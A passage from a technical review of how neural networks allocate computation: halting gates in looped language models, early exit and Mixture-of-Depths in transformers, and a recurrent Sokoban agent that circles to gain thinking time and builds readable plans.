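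Moosa and colleagues also added both deciders to a Llama language model that repeats a block of layers eight times. They trained the model further on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions made from templates. Two harder versions add one or two clauses to each question.

| Questions | Fixed depth of 8 | Early decider | Stepwise decider |
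|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.3% correct | 45.7%, 6.06 steps | 43.7%, 4.11 steps |
| One clause added | 23.5% | 24.1%, 6.00 steps | 23.0%, 4.11 steps |
| Two clauses added | 5.8% | 5.8%, 5.98 steps | 5.1%, 4.00 steps |

Neither variant used more steps on the harder questions. Both used slightly fewer, by 0.08 and 0.11 of a step, so depth probably hardly depended on the question. Stopping early could have been strategic, since even the full eight steps solved only 5.8% of the hardest set, but such a strategy would surely have produced larger reductions. The step counts are also averages per token, and a harder word problem may need a longer answer without making each token harder to predict.

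### Language models that loop

Several groups have since built stopping mechanisms into larger language models that repeat their layers. The best studied is Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times per token, and a gate gives a stopping probability after each loop. In the first stage of training, the loss is the expected prediction loss minus a bonus for entropy in the stopping distribution. This is mathematically equivalent to PonderNet's objective with a uniform preset distribution, so it does not penalize extra loops. Zhu and colleagues chose the uniform distribution so that stopping would depend on the difficulty of the input and not on a general preference for less computation.

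In the second stage of Ouro's training, the rest of the model stays frozen while the gate learns from how much one more loop would reduce the loss. This closely matches the benefit term in the value of computation, so of these gates, Ouro's is the most likely to estimate how much further computation would help.

The exits reported in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) don't look much like strategic allocation of computation. Tokens exited mainly after the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and almost never after the first. Most exited at the same depth as the token before. The researchers attribute this pattern to the entropy bonus, which applies to each token separately. Suppose there are one easy token and one hard token, two possible depths, and a uniform preset distribution. If the easy token always stops at the first depth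 and the hard one always stops at the second, each incurs a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), even though this is the desired allocation. If the penalty instead applies to the average over both tokens, it is zero because the average is evenly split between the two depths.

Mishra and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with the penalty applied either to each token or to the average. Most tokens stopped at the same depth under the per-token penalty, but exit depths varied widely under the average penalty. In the few samples they examined from the latter, commas and spaces tended to exit early. Whether varied exits develop seems to depend on how the objective applies the penalty.

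The gate in the released Ouro models may still be useful. On six hard benchmarks, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro scored 48.9% with two loops for every token and 61.8% with three. When Mishra and colleagues used the gate to set the number of loops for each token, with a method that actually skips the later loops, the model scored 58.5% with an average of 2.3 loops. The extra 0.3 loops per token gave about three-quarters of the improvement from a full third loop. This suggests that the gate assigns further loops to tokens that benefit from them, though confirming it would require a comparison with loops assigned at random. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) also describes Ouro's gate as effective, and reports that its exits are spread over three of the four depths.

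Problem difficulty has little visible effect on what happens inside the loops. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models on mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The number of times a token's leading prediction changed from one loop to the next differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, the prediction for 76% to 89% of generated tokens settled in the first loop. Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops later.

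Two facts make the gate's delay in stopping weaker evidence against it. First, Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, though it was trained with four, which left more room for delay. Second, the probabilities kept shifting after the leading token had settled, so later loops could still lower the prediction loss, which the gate learned from. Someone who only needs the leading token would still want the gate to stop much sooner.

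A gate that estimates the value of another loop should outperform one that only measures uncertainty. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident or when its activations have nearly stopped changing. The gate and the best simple rule performed about equally well across two model sizes and six benchmarks. The rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three.

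Popescu and colleagues also trained small networks on modular arithmetic and found one reason learned gates can perform poorly. During joint training, the stopping probabilities determine how much the prediction at each step counts towards the loss. If the gate rarely stops at step 2, training does little to improve the prediction there, and the gate then learns to keep passing over that step. Networks trained with fixed weights on every step, and stopped by a confidence rule, reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 steps, while jointly trained gates needed 2.8 or more. When they froze one of the fixed-weight networks and trained a new gate on top, the gate did well. However, more steps can solve every problem in this task, so another step helps in nearly the same cases where the network is uncertain. This makes a confidence rule look better than it would on problems the network can't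 solve.

Such comparisons also depend on how the experimenter sets the stopping threshold. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) compared Ouro's gate with a trained probe on 8,517 multiple-choice questions, aiming to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. The probe saved 5.3 percentage points more of the four-loop budget than the gate when he required statistical confidence that a threshold met this limit, but the gate saved 2.2 points more when he accepted a simple estimate. On a benchmark not used to set up the probe, the probe stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy, while the gate stayed within the limit. He also notes that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token before selecting which loop's output to use, so the gate saves no computation as published.

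Mixture-of-Recursions, by Bae and colleagues (2025), uses a router to select which tokens get another pass through the shared layers. As with LongCat-Flash's experts, the designer controls the total computation and the network learns how to divide it. Moosa and colleagues point out that the published tests of this model and of Ouro mostly used ordinary language benchmarks, where nobody can check a token's depth against the computation it needed.

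### A price set before the network runs

In all of these systems the designer provides the mechanism for stopping. Some designers also penalize further computation, and changing the penalty changes the network's behaviour. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained image classifiers that make a prediction at each of five steps and learn how much weight to give each one, with a penalty for weight on later steps. As the penalty rose from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, the networks relied less and less on the later predictions. For the same average time, networks that could vary their timing from image to image were more accurate than those that could not. The time they spent on an image was also related to how long people took to classify it, even after allowing for the image's difficulty.

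But each computation penalty in this experiment required a new network, so no network had to learn how its stopping should depend on the penalty. The same is true of Graves's networks and ANIRA. A user can make a trained model stop sooner by lowering the threshold on its accumulated stopping probability, as Mishra and colleagues did with Ouro. This adjustment happens outside the network and leaves the gate's outputs for a given state unchanged, even though it resembles raising the penalty.

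Butkus and colleagues also tested the networks on partly covered images, which were absent from training. The networks took more time as more of the image was covered. This makes sense if a few more steps can recover what is missing. But as the covered area grows, further steps can recover less, and a network that weighed the benefit of more steps against the time they take would eventually start to answer sooner.

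These results place learned stopping at the level of difficulty detection, with ANIRA's stepwise decider towards the top of that level. Its depth varies with details of the problem that affect how much work remains, and its training objective would have rewarded full strategic allocation. Two changes to training would strengthen that incentive. If the penalty for computation varied between problems and the network received it as an input, the network could no longer build one fixed trade-off into its weights. If training also included problems the network couldn't solve however long it ran, continuing whenever a problem looked hard would often increase the penalty without producing a solution.

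## How ordinary language models use their fixed number of layers

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, but it could still use its layers differently for different tokens. On an easy token, the later layers might add almost nothing, while on a hard one, each layer might build on the results of the one before.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A transformer makes its prediction by normalising the residual stream after the last layer and multiplying it by an output matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Since each layer only adds to the stream, researchers can apply the same step after any layer l:

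p(l) = softmax(W × Norm(h(l)))

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist, applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer's output to get a score for each possible next token, then uses the softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The result shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Early layers may hold information in a form that the output matrix can't decode, so a later method, the tuned lens, first applies a linear correction, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

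Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these first predictions. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5 of 32 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

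The result for determiners is weaker evidence than it looks, because a layer that predicts common words regardless of context will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. The experiment on factual answers avoids most of this problem. When Pythia gave a correct three-token answer, such as "New York City", the later tokens were easier to predict once the model had the first, and their predictions formed earlier. The first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. But the remaining layers still run, and the lens can't show whether they do anything useful.

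### Early exit

If the right token often has the highest probability well before the last layer, an engineer can save computation by stopping the model early. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known system for this, called CALM. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score, and it outputs the most probable token as soon as the score reaches a threshold. One such score is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If these are 0.70 and 0.20 after layer 3, the score is 0.50, so CALM outputs the token there if the threshold is 0.4 but continues to layer 4 if it is 0.8.

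The main test model had eight decoder layers, which generate the output. On news summaries, an oracle given the last layer's choice in advance could exit at the first layer that matched it, using 1.53 layers per token with almost no loss of quality. Exiting based on the model's actual confidence score took 5.73 layers per token when the summary had to stay very close to the full model's, and 2.62 under a looser limit.

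Schuster and colleagues set CALM's threshold from outside the network. They tried values from high to low on sample texts and kept the lowest one that still met a user's quality limit with 95% confidence. They also found it useful to lower the threshold as the text went on, because an early mistake can spoil more of the output than a late one. This is quite a sensible way to weigh savings against harm, but the engineers devised it. CALM uses differences between tokens to save computation, without the network choosing how much to use on each one. Changing the threshold doesn't change the activations the network computes before it exits, apart from side effects of the layers that earlier tokens skipped.

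Confidence doesn't show whether another layer would help. Schuster and colleagues also tried a small classifier that addressed this more directly by predicting whether the current leading token already matched the last layer's. At the same quality limits, however, the classifier used more layers than stopping based on the probability gap in every test.

CALM's model wasn't quite an ordinary one, because its training also scored the predictions at intermediate layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models without that preparation. Their oracle exited once a layer's scores for the next token were similar enough to the last layer's, with the threshold chosen to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. It could skip very little:

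| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge | Layers skipped, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is less useful in newer models, though GPT-OSS, one of the newest they tested, allowed the most skipping. They also found that the way activations approach their final form varied little between inputs, so this pattern seems to depend mainly on the model.

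Easy tokens don't necessarily need nearly every layer. This oracle compared scores across the whole vocabulary, whereas CALM's required only the top token to match. The middle layers may also have done the important computation in a form that the output matrix can't decode. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the last layer during training, which Wei and colleagues attribute to layers specialising.

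### Competing for places in a layer

Mixture-of-Depths, a design from Google DeepMind, gives the network a real part in the allocation. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, restricted every second layer to a fixed number of tokens, and the rest pass by unchanged. A router computes a weight r for each token, and the tokens with the highest weights get the places. The best version had 256 places for a sequence of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. A token x that gets a place becomes

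x′ = x + r × f

where f is what attention and the MLP would normally add. Because r multiplies f, training can adjust it according to

∂L/∂r = (∂L/∂x′) · f

Training therefore raises a selected token's weight when adding more of the layer's output would reduce the loss. This signal is closer to the value of computation than a confidence score is, because it reflects whether the layer helps rather than how difficult the token is. The loss also includes later predictions. Later tokens cannot attend at that layer to tokens that skipped it, so, as Raposo and colleagues point out, routing has to balance the current prediction against future ones. Tokens that skip the layer produce no such gradient, so the router can learn only indirectly, from similar tokens that were selected, whether the skipped ones would have benefited.

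A 220-million-parameter model of this kind slightly outperformed a standard one of the same size and ran its training steps over 60% faster. Random routing made performance drastically worse, so it matters which tokens are selected. In a preliminary analysis, tokens that used more layers tended to be ones where the model was uncertain about its next prediction. This is consistent with the model either detecting difficulty or estimating how much a token would benefit from more computation.

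The designer sets the total number of places, and the network chooses which tokens get them. During training, a difficult proof therefore gets exactly as many places as a shopping list of the same length. The network faces a trade-off because giving a place to one token denies it to another, but it never has to decide whether using all the places is worthwhile.

Later systems kept this division of labour. Meituan's LongCat-Flash, whose router can send tokens to experts that do nothing, held the average close to 8 working experts per token during training, while the standard deviation between tokens grew to 3. A smaller successor, described in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters per token. *X-MoD* (2026) extends Mixture-of-Depths to longer runs of restricted layers, where routers may keep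 selecting the same few tokens, so it adds a bias against tokens that have already been selected. Some of the resulting spread of computation across tokens comes from this bias and is therefore weak evidence of which tokens need the computation.

Researchers have also added such choices to existing models. *What Layers When* (2025) trains gates on top of a pretrained model and saves up to 15% of computation on long reasoning tasks while keeping over 90% of the accuracy. The early layers gave more computation to punctuation, and the deeper ones gave more to content words. Gupta and colleagues found that punctuation is easy to predict, but at a comma the model has to predict what comes next, which may be hard. In *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026), the user requests an average depth, and the router runs more layers where the next token is uncertain, even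 though it doesn't receive that uncertainty as an input. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) keeps the weights unchanged and searches for a better sequence of layers for each question, skipping some and repeating others. Better sequences often exist, so the standard order isn't best for every input, but an ordinary model can't switch to another.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

Csordás and colleagues looked for adaptive use of depth in unmodified models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and checked their results on its 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models.

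They first divided the size of what each layer adds to the residual stream by the size of the stream itself. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the 70B model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the additions changed at about the same point as the drop. Most earlier layers partly erased what was in the stream, while later layers strengthened it.

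A small addition can still matter, so the researchers also skipped layers one at a time and recorded how much the later layers' additions changed. Layers in the second half were about as important as early ones for the current prediction, but skipping one of these second-half layers had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens. The second half of the model seems mostly to make separate adjustments to the next prediction, with little building on earlier results.

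To compare questions of different difficulty, they reduced these effects to a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l. In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2.0, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 3.0. If the model does later steps in later layers, a problem that requires more steps should produce a higher score. Csordás and colleagues used 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that link several facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either.

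The depth score counts only effects on later tokens. If a hard question made the upper layers contribute more to predicting the very next token, the score wouldn't show it. The MATH test also averages over positions in a written solution, and most individual tokens may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models and to reasoning models made from them by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. One of their measures is the layer at which additions switch from erasing to strengthening:

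| Model | Everyday sentences | School mathematics | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 48 layers | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 14B reasoning version | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| 32B, 64 layers | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| 32B reasoning version | 42 | 42 | 46 |

The reasoning versions don't use more depth per token, so their advantage probably comes from writing more tokens. Hu and colleagues also conclude that depth doesn't adapt to difficulty. In these four models the switch does come three or four layers later for contest mathematics than for everyday sentences, but in three of them it comes at the same layer for school and contest problems, which are more similar kinds of text. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) gives a reason to distrust small gaps between datasets, since the mix of token types can look like a difference in depth use. The measures are also noisy. One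 put the effective depth of the smallest reasoning model at layer 20 for everyday sentences, layer 1 for school mathematics and layer 24 for contest problems.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averaging over many tokens had hidden the effect. They used short family stories that end just before a one-word answer. If John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each story linked 2 to 10 family relationships, and there were 100 stories of each length.

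In most of the smaller models, accuracy under the logit lens started to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Curth and colleagues then changed one relationship in a story and restored the original activations at a single token and layer, to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer. They describe the evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models as limited, which seems right, but the evidence counts against the claim that depth never varies.

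Their fine-tuned models gave clearer results. When they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, answers to longer chains emerged at later layers, especially in the bigger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and could handle longer stories. These models' answers appeared at similar depths for stories of every length, although they too combined information over more layers in longer stories.

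Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but that fine-tuning a Llama model made only a marginal difference. They judged the small models by inspecting four examples, so the result for them is suggestive at best. Together, the two studies suggest that a standard transformer can learn to use depth adaptively, but that training on general text doesn't encourage it much.

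Even if a model reached its answers in later layers on longer chains, that wouldn't establish strategic allocation. A network that works through the links one by one will finish later on a longer chain without estimating whether the extra steps are worthwhile.

### Different work in the same layers

A flat depth score doesn't rule out strategic allocation either, because it wouldn't reflect choices about what to compute at a given layer.

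*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that deep transformers learn to use what they extract from the text at one layer to determine what they look for at the next, much as a doctor orders a second test after seeing the first result. A shallow model has to select everything it will extract at once. When the researchers altered intermediate activations, later layers looked for different information. The number of layers is fixed, but what they work on depends on which possibilities are still open.

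It is less clear how much of this happens in large language models. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most of their layers behave like members of an ensemble, whose similar estimates become more accurate when averaged. Such layers would improve most predictions slightly and leave little extra computation for the hard ones. However, the finding doesn't cover every layer, and a few layers that select what the others process could still have a large effect.

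## Recurrent agents that learn to take extra time to think

A network that acts in an environment over many steps can get more computation by delaying its next useful action. To do this, it needs a memory that carries unfinished work from one step to the next, which recurrent networks have, and something harmless to do in the meantime. One small recurrent agent that plays Sokoban seems to have learned to delay for this reason, although its designers gave it no waiting action and penalized it for every step.

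### Sokoban and the price of a delay

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of floor squares and walls, in which the player has to get every box onto a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it, cannot pull one, and can push only one at a time. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A single push can make a level unsolvable early on, but walking around without pushing a box is harmless, so a player who is unsure should think before pushing.

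Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own version, with 1.29 million parameters, and studied what happens inside it. The network sees a picture of a 10-by-10 board with four boxes. Before each move, it runs three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation, and it carries its internal state over to the next move. After two billion steps of practice, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels.

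The agent has four actions, one for each direction. It gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 for every step, yet early in some levels it walks in a circle and returns to the square it started from without touching a box.

A four-step circle costs 0.4 and runs the layers another twelve times. If we ignore discounting and the rewards for single boxes, the circle pays when

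10 × (rise in the chance of solving the level) > 0.4

so it has to raise that chance by more than four percentage points. The true threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that has locked a level keeps losing 0.1 per step until time runs out, which makes failure worse and lowers the threshold. Discounting raises it. Training shrinks each reward by 3% for every step of delay, so a four-step circle takes about 11% off the value of the bonus, and this hurts most when the agent would probably have solved the level anyway.

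Taufeeque and colleagues give the agent extra time without a penalty by using what they call thinking steps. In each one, they show the network the same picture again and ignore its move, so its internal state advances while the board stays the same. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. If the agent had waited six steps on its own, it would have lost 0.6 in reward, and by the simple calculation the wait would have needed to add six percentage points to make up for that. Waiting that long on every level is barely worthwhile at best, and it makes more sense to wait only on the levels where time helps.

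Extra thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an obvious early push spoils a later one. In one level, the agent without extra time pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked a second box's route while trying to deliver a third. With six thinking steps, it delivered the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

### A plan that researchers can read and edit

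To find out what the extra time does, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe on the network's internal state. For each square of the board, the probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box from there, if at all. Its F1 score, which balances missed pushes against false alarms, was 86.4% on hard levels. The probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a training level takes 30 steps, so 50 steps often covers the whole solution.

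They then edited the state to see whether behaviour followed. If h is the activations at a square and p is the probe's direction for a push upwards, the probe's score for "up" is p·h. The smallest change that raises this score to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / (p·p)

The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The agent changed its action to match the edit in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures seemed to be edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them. The rate rose to 82.5%. Allowing three attempts makes the test easier, but even the single-attempt rate is far above the rates for a probe of the agent's own walking direction (7.1%, or 20.7% with three attempts). The agent's behaviour depends mainly on its plan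 for the boxes, and it works out the walking as needed.

The plan is unfinished when a level begins. During thinking steps, the chains of pushes that the probe reads from the boxes grow longer and more closely match what the agent eventually does. A ResNet also had a readable plan, but its plan did not improve from one step to the next. The ResNet has no memory between moves and starts over from the current picture each time, so walking in a circle would not help it.

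### What happens to the plan during a circle

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, give a median start of step 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority begin much later. One would expect circling to start early if its purpose were to avoid fatal pushes, since a bad first push can make the level unsolvable.

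On hard levels, the researchers compared steps that were part of a circle with steps at the same point in other episodes that were not. They had to match the timing because plans are always worse at the start of a level.

| | Circles | Other steps at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan (for circles, at the first step) | 51% | 68% |
| Improvement in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
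| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The difference in the first row is the most informative. The agent tends to circle when its plan is poor, even after accounting for how early in the level it is. "Poor" here means that the plan doesn't match the agent's own later moves well. Those moves may not be good ones, but a plan that the agent will soon abandon is presumably not ready to act on. The faster improvement is weaker evidence because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, so some of the difference would probably appear whatever the agent was doing.

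Two interventions come closer to showing why the agent walks in circles. When the experimenters forced it to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had already received the time that circling would have given it. In the other test, they waited until the agent was about to begin a circle and made it think for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the circle for at least 30 steps.

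The walking therefore contributes little, and the agent usually arrives at the same moves even when its view doesn't change. The second test can't show how often the agent needed the extra time. On some levels, it might have followed the same path if the researchers had cut out the circle and put nothing in its place. Only that comparison would separate the levels where waiting changed the outcome from those where it didn't.

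### Making it cheaper to stand still

Reinforcement learning can leave useless habits in place if they reduce reward only slightly, and circling might be one of them. To rule this out, Taufeeque and colleagues added an action for standing still and varied its penalty. They trained three new networks for 800 million steps at each of four penalties: 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.1. The penalty for moving was always 0.1.

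As the penalty for standing still fell, the networks stood still more and circled less. Total stalling, which counts both, stayed about constant and if anything fell slightly. This fits the idea that the agent circles to gain time, because it should then prefer whichever way of gaining time is penalized least. If circles were just clumsy movement that training had not yet removed, most of them should have remained when the penalty for standing still was low.

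I find this the most convincing evidence in the study. A penalty on every step should slowly eliminate any delay that brings no benefit, but the delay persisted in each new network. Training changed only its form, and the networks learned to use a less penalized form where one was available.

It is less clear that the amount of delay depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.05 per step, four steps of waiting add a penalty of 0.2, so by the simple calculation they need to raise the chance of success by only two percentage points. A network that weighed the benefit of waiting against the penalty should have waited longer. The researchers had expected the total to stay constant because every step still carries a penalty and it is still best to finish quickly. That explains why the agents didn't wait forever, but not why they waited no longer when the penalty was halved. Longer waiting may have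 offered little further benefit. Discounting makes delayed rewards worth less whatever the penalty, and the original agent's success rate dipped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, so extra thinking stops helping it fairly soon.

The share of levels solved also fell from 70% to 60% in this experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues describe performance as similar, but that drop is about twice the gain the original agent got from six free thinking steps. The retrained networks probably differed in more than how they stalled, and one would expect a weaker player to need more time, so the steady total is hard to interpret precisely. Each network faced only one penalty, so the adjustment happened during training, as it did with the image classifiers of Butkus and colleagues.

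The researchers excluded any stalling after the last box that the agent managed to place. Once a level becomes unsolvable, the agent circles uselessly until the time limit, and those steps would have swamped the rest of the data. Sokoban also can't test whether the agent gives up on hopeless problems, because the agent has no way to resign and, in the original game, every step of a lost level carries the same penalty whatever the agent does.

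### Needless circles and missing ones

Some circles look accidental even early in a level. About a quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps, and in a smaller version of the network, which has one layer that runs once per move, closer to 40% remained. The distributions of plan improvement inside and outside circles also overlap. On a level the researchers built with two equally good routes, the agent went right for three steps, walked back to the start and then went left. This meets their definition of a circle, but it looks more like wavering than thinking.

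The agent also fails to wait on levels where it should. On the levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' informal account of the work, notes that haste may be a reasonable policy, because an agent that solves fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward in total. That may be true of the policy as a whole, but on these levels a few more steps would have reduced the agent's reward by well under 1 and gained it 10, so an agent that could recognise them would have waited.

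The same weakness appears on unfamiliar levels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on bigger boards, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The network solved one large level only after 128 forced thinking steps. The limit left it enough time to gain the same amount of thinking by circling, but it didn't do so. More thinking doesn't always help, though. The network solved another level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

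A probe for whether the agent was currently circling reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for guessing "yes" every time. The network apparently doesn't clearly represent that it is circling. Its circling could still serve a purpose, since it could avoid pushing while its plan is weak, but the result counts against the idea that it plans to wait a set number of steps.

In the 2024 study, the researchers also looked for signs that the agent held several complete plans at once, predicted how each would turn out and picked the best. They found none, although the probe sometimes showed the agent replacing one plan with another. They could read the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly from its overall state, but this estimate probably just reflected the number of squares the agent was going to step on. The researchers had low confidence in their conclusion that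 the network does no explicit search.

The benefit of extra thinking time also did not track the number of positions that A* has to examine to solve a level. A* is a standard search algorithm that first explores the positions through which the solution might be shortest. That number reflects how hard a level is for A*, which may differ from how hard it is for the network, so the mismatch doesn't mean that the agent waits at the wrong times. But it leaves researchers without an independent measure of how much thought a level requires from this network, like the one Moosa and colleagues had for arithmetic.

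### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of how the network builds its plan. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. In some, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right when one is there. Others represent pushes in other directions or the agent's own steps. Fifty-nine channels hold such plans, and the researchers call them path channels.

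To test the labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so that these channels could still respond to the current picture but couldn't carry a plan over from one step to the next. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference. Editing the path channels also redirected the agent more reliably than editing along the earlier probes, with the success rate for the agent's own steps rising from 20.7% to 53.2%. The earlier probes had put some weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

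The network builds its plan from both ends. Suppose a box has to travel right along a corridor to a target. The network first activates the "push right" channel next to the box and next to the target. Small blocks of learned weights, called plan-extension kernels, then copy the activation to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two segments meet. Other kernels let the route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights, so plans tend to run straight until something blocks them.

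Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same kernels carry these numbers back along a segment that leads nowhere, which erases the segment and leaves room for another route. Where two routes compete at the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and soon only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both channels stayed active.

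This explains why extra time to think helps. The kernels extend a plan by only a few squares on each run through the layers, so a long or winding route needs several moves' worth of computation before its ends connect. If the agent pushes before then, it acts on an incomplete plan. Making the kernels 1.4 times stronger let the network maintain longer paths, and it then solved a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

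The account also revises the earlier negative result about rival plans. The network does compare alternatives, but it compares the activation strengths of different directions at a square rather than the predicted outcomes of whole plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think these activations are similar to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser. Whether it meets the definition of Hubinger and colleagues depends on how strictly one defines "search" and "objective", since the network never scores a complete plan. The researchers found the same kernels and the same competition between directions in four more networks that they trained separately.

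The strength of a path's activation does not depend on its length, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent still tends to choose short paths because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the first complete path suppresses the others. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Training with a penalty per step therefore produced a network that usually behaves as if it counted steps, but does not represent the penalty in its plans.

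Circling may work in much the same way. The agent could wait to push until some route from a box is strong enough, using a threshold that training has tuned to the usual penalty for a step and the usual danger of a mistake. This learned shortcut would often give the right answer on familiar levels. It would also produce the mistakes described above: a fragment of a route can pass the threshold on a level where it leads to disaster, and the threshold would not adjust for a much larger board, where the agent should wait much longer.

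### Thinking as an action

The Sokoban agent had to discover a way to wait, but other researchers have given recurrent networks an explicit choice between acting and thinking. This makes it much easier to see when a network thinks and how it benefits. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) does this with a small maze game. A player moves around a 4-by-4 grid with walls, looking for a hidden reward. After finding it, the player jumps to a random square and can return to the same place to collect the reward again. Each maze lasts 20 seconds.

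Their network had 100 recurrent units. At every turn it could either move in one of four directions, which used up 400 milliseconds, or perform a rollout, which used up 120. In a rollout, the network simulated up to eight of its own moves with a learned model of the maze, stopping if the simulation reached the reward. It then received the simulated moves as an extra input, along with a signal for whether they had succeeded. As in Sokoban, the extra time gave the network only more computation, because a rollout contained nothing that it couldn't in principle have computed already.

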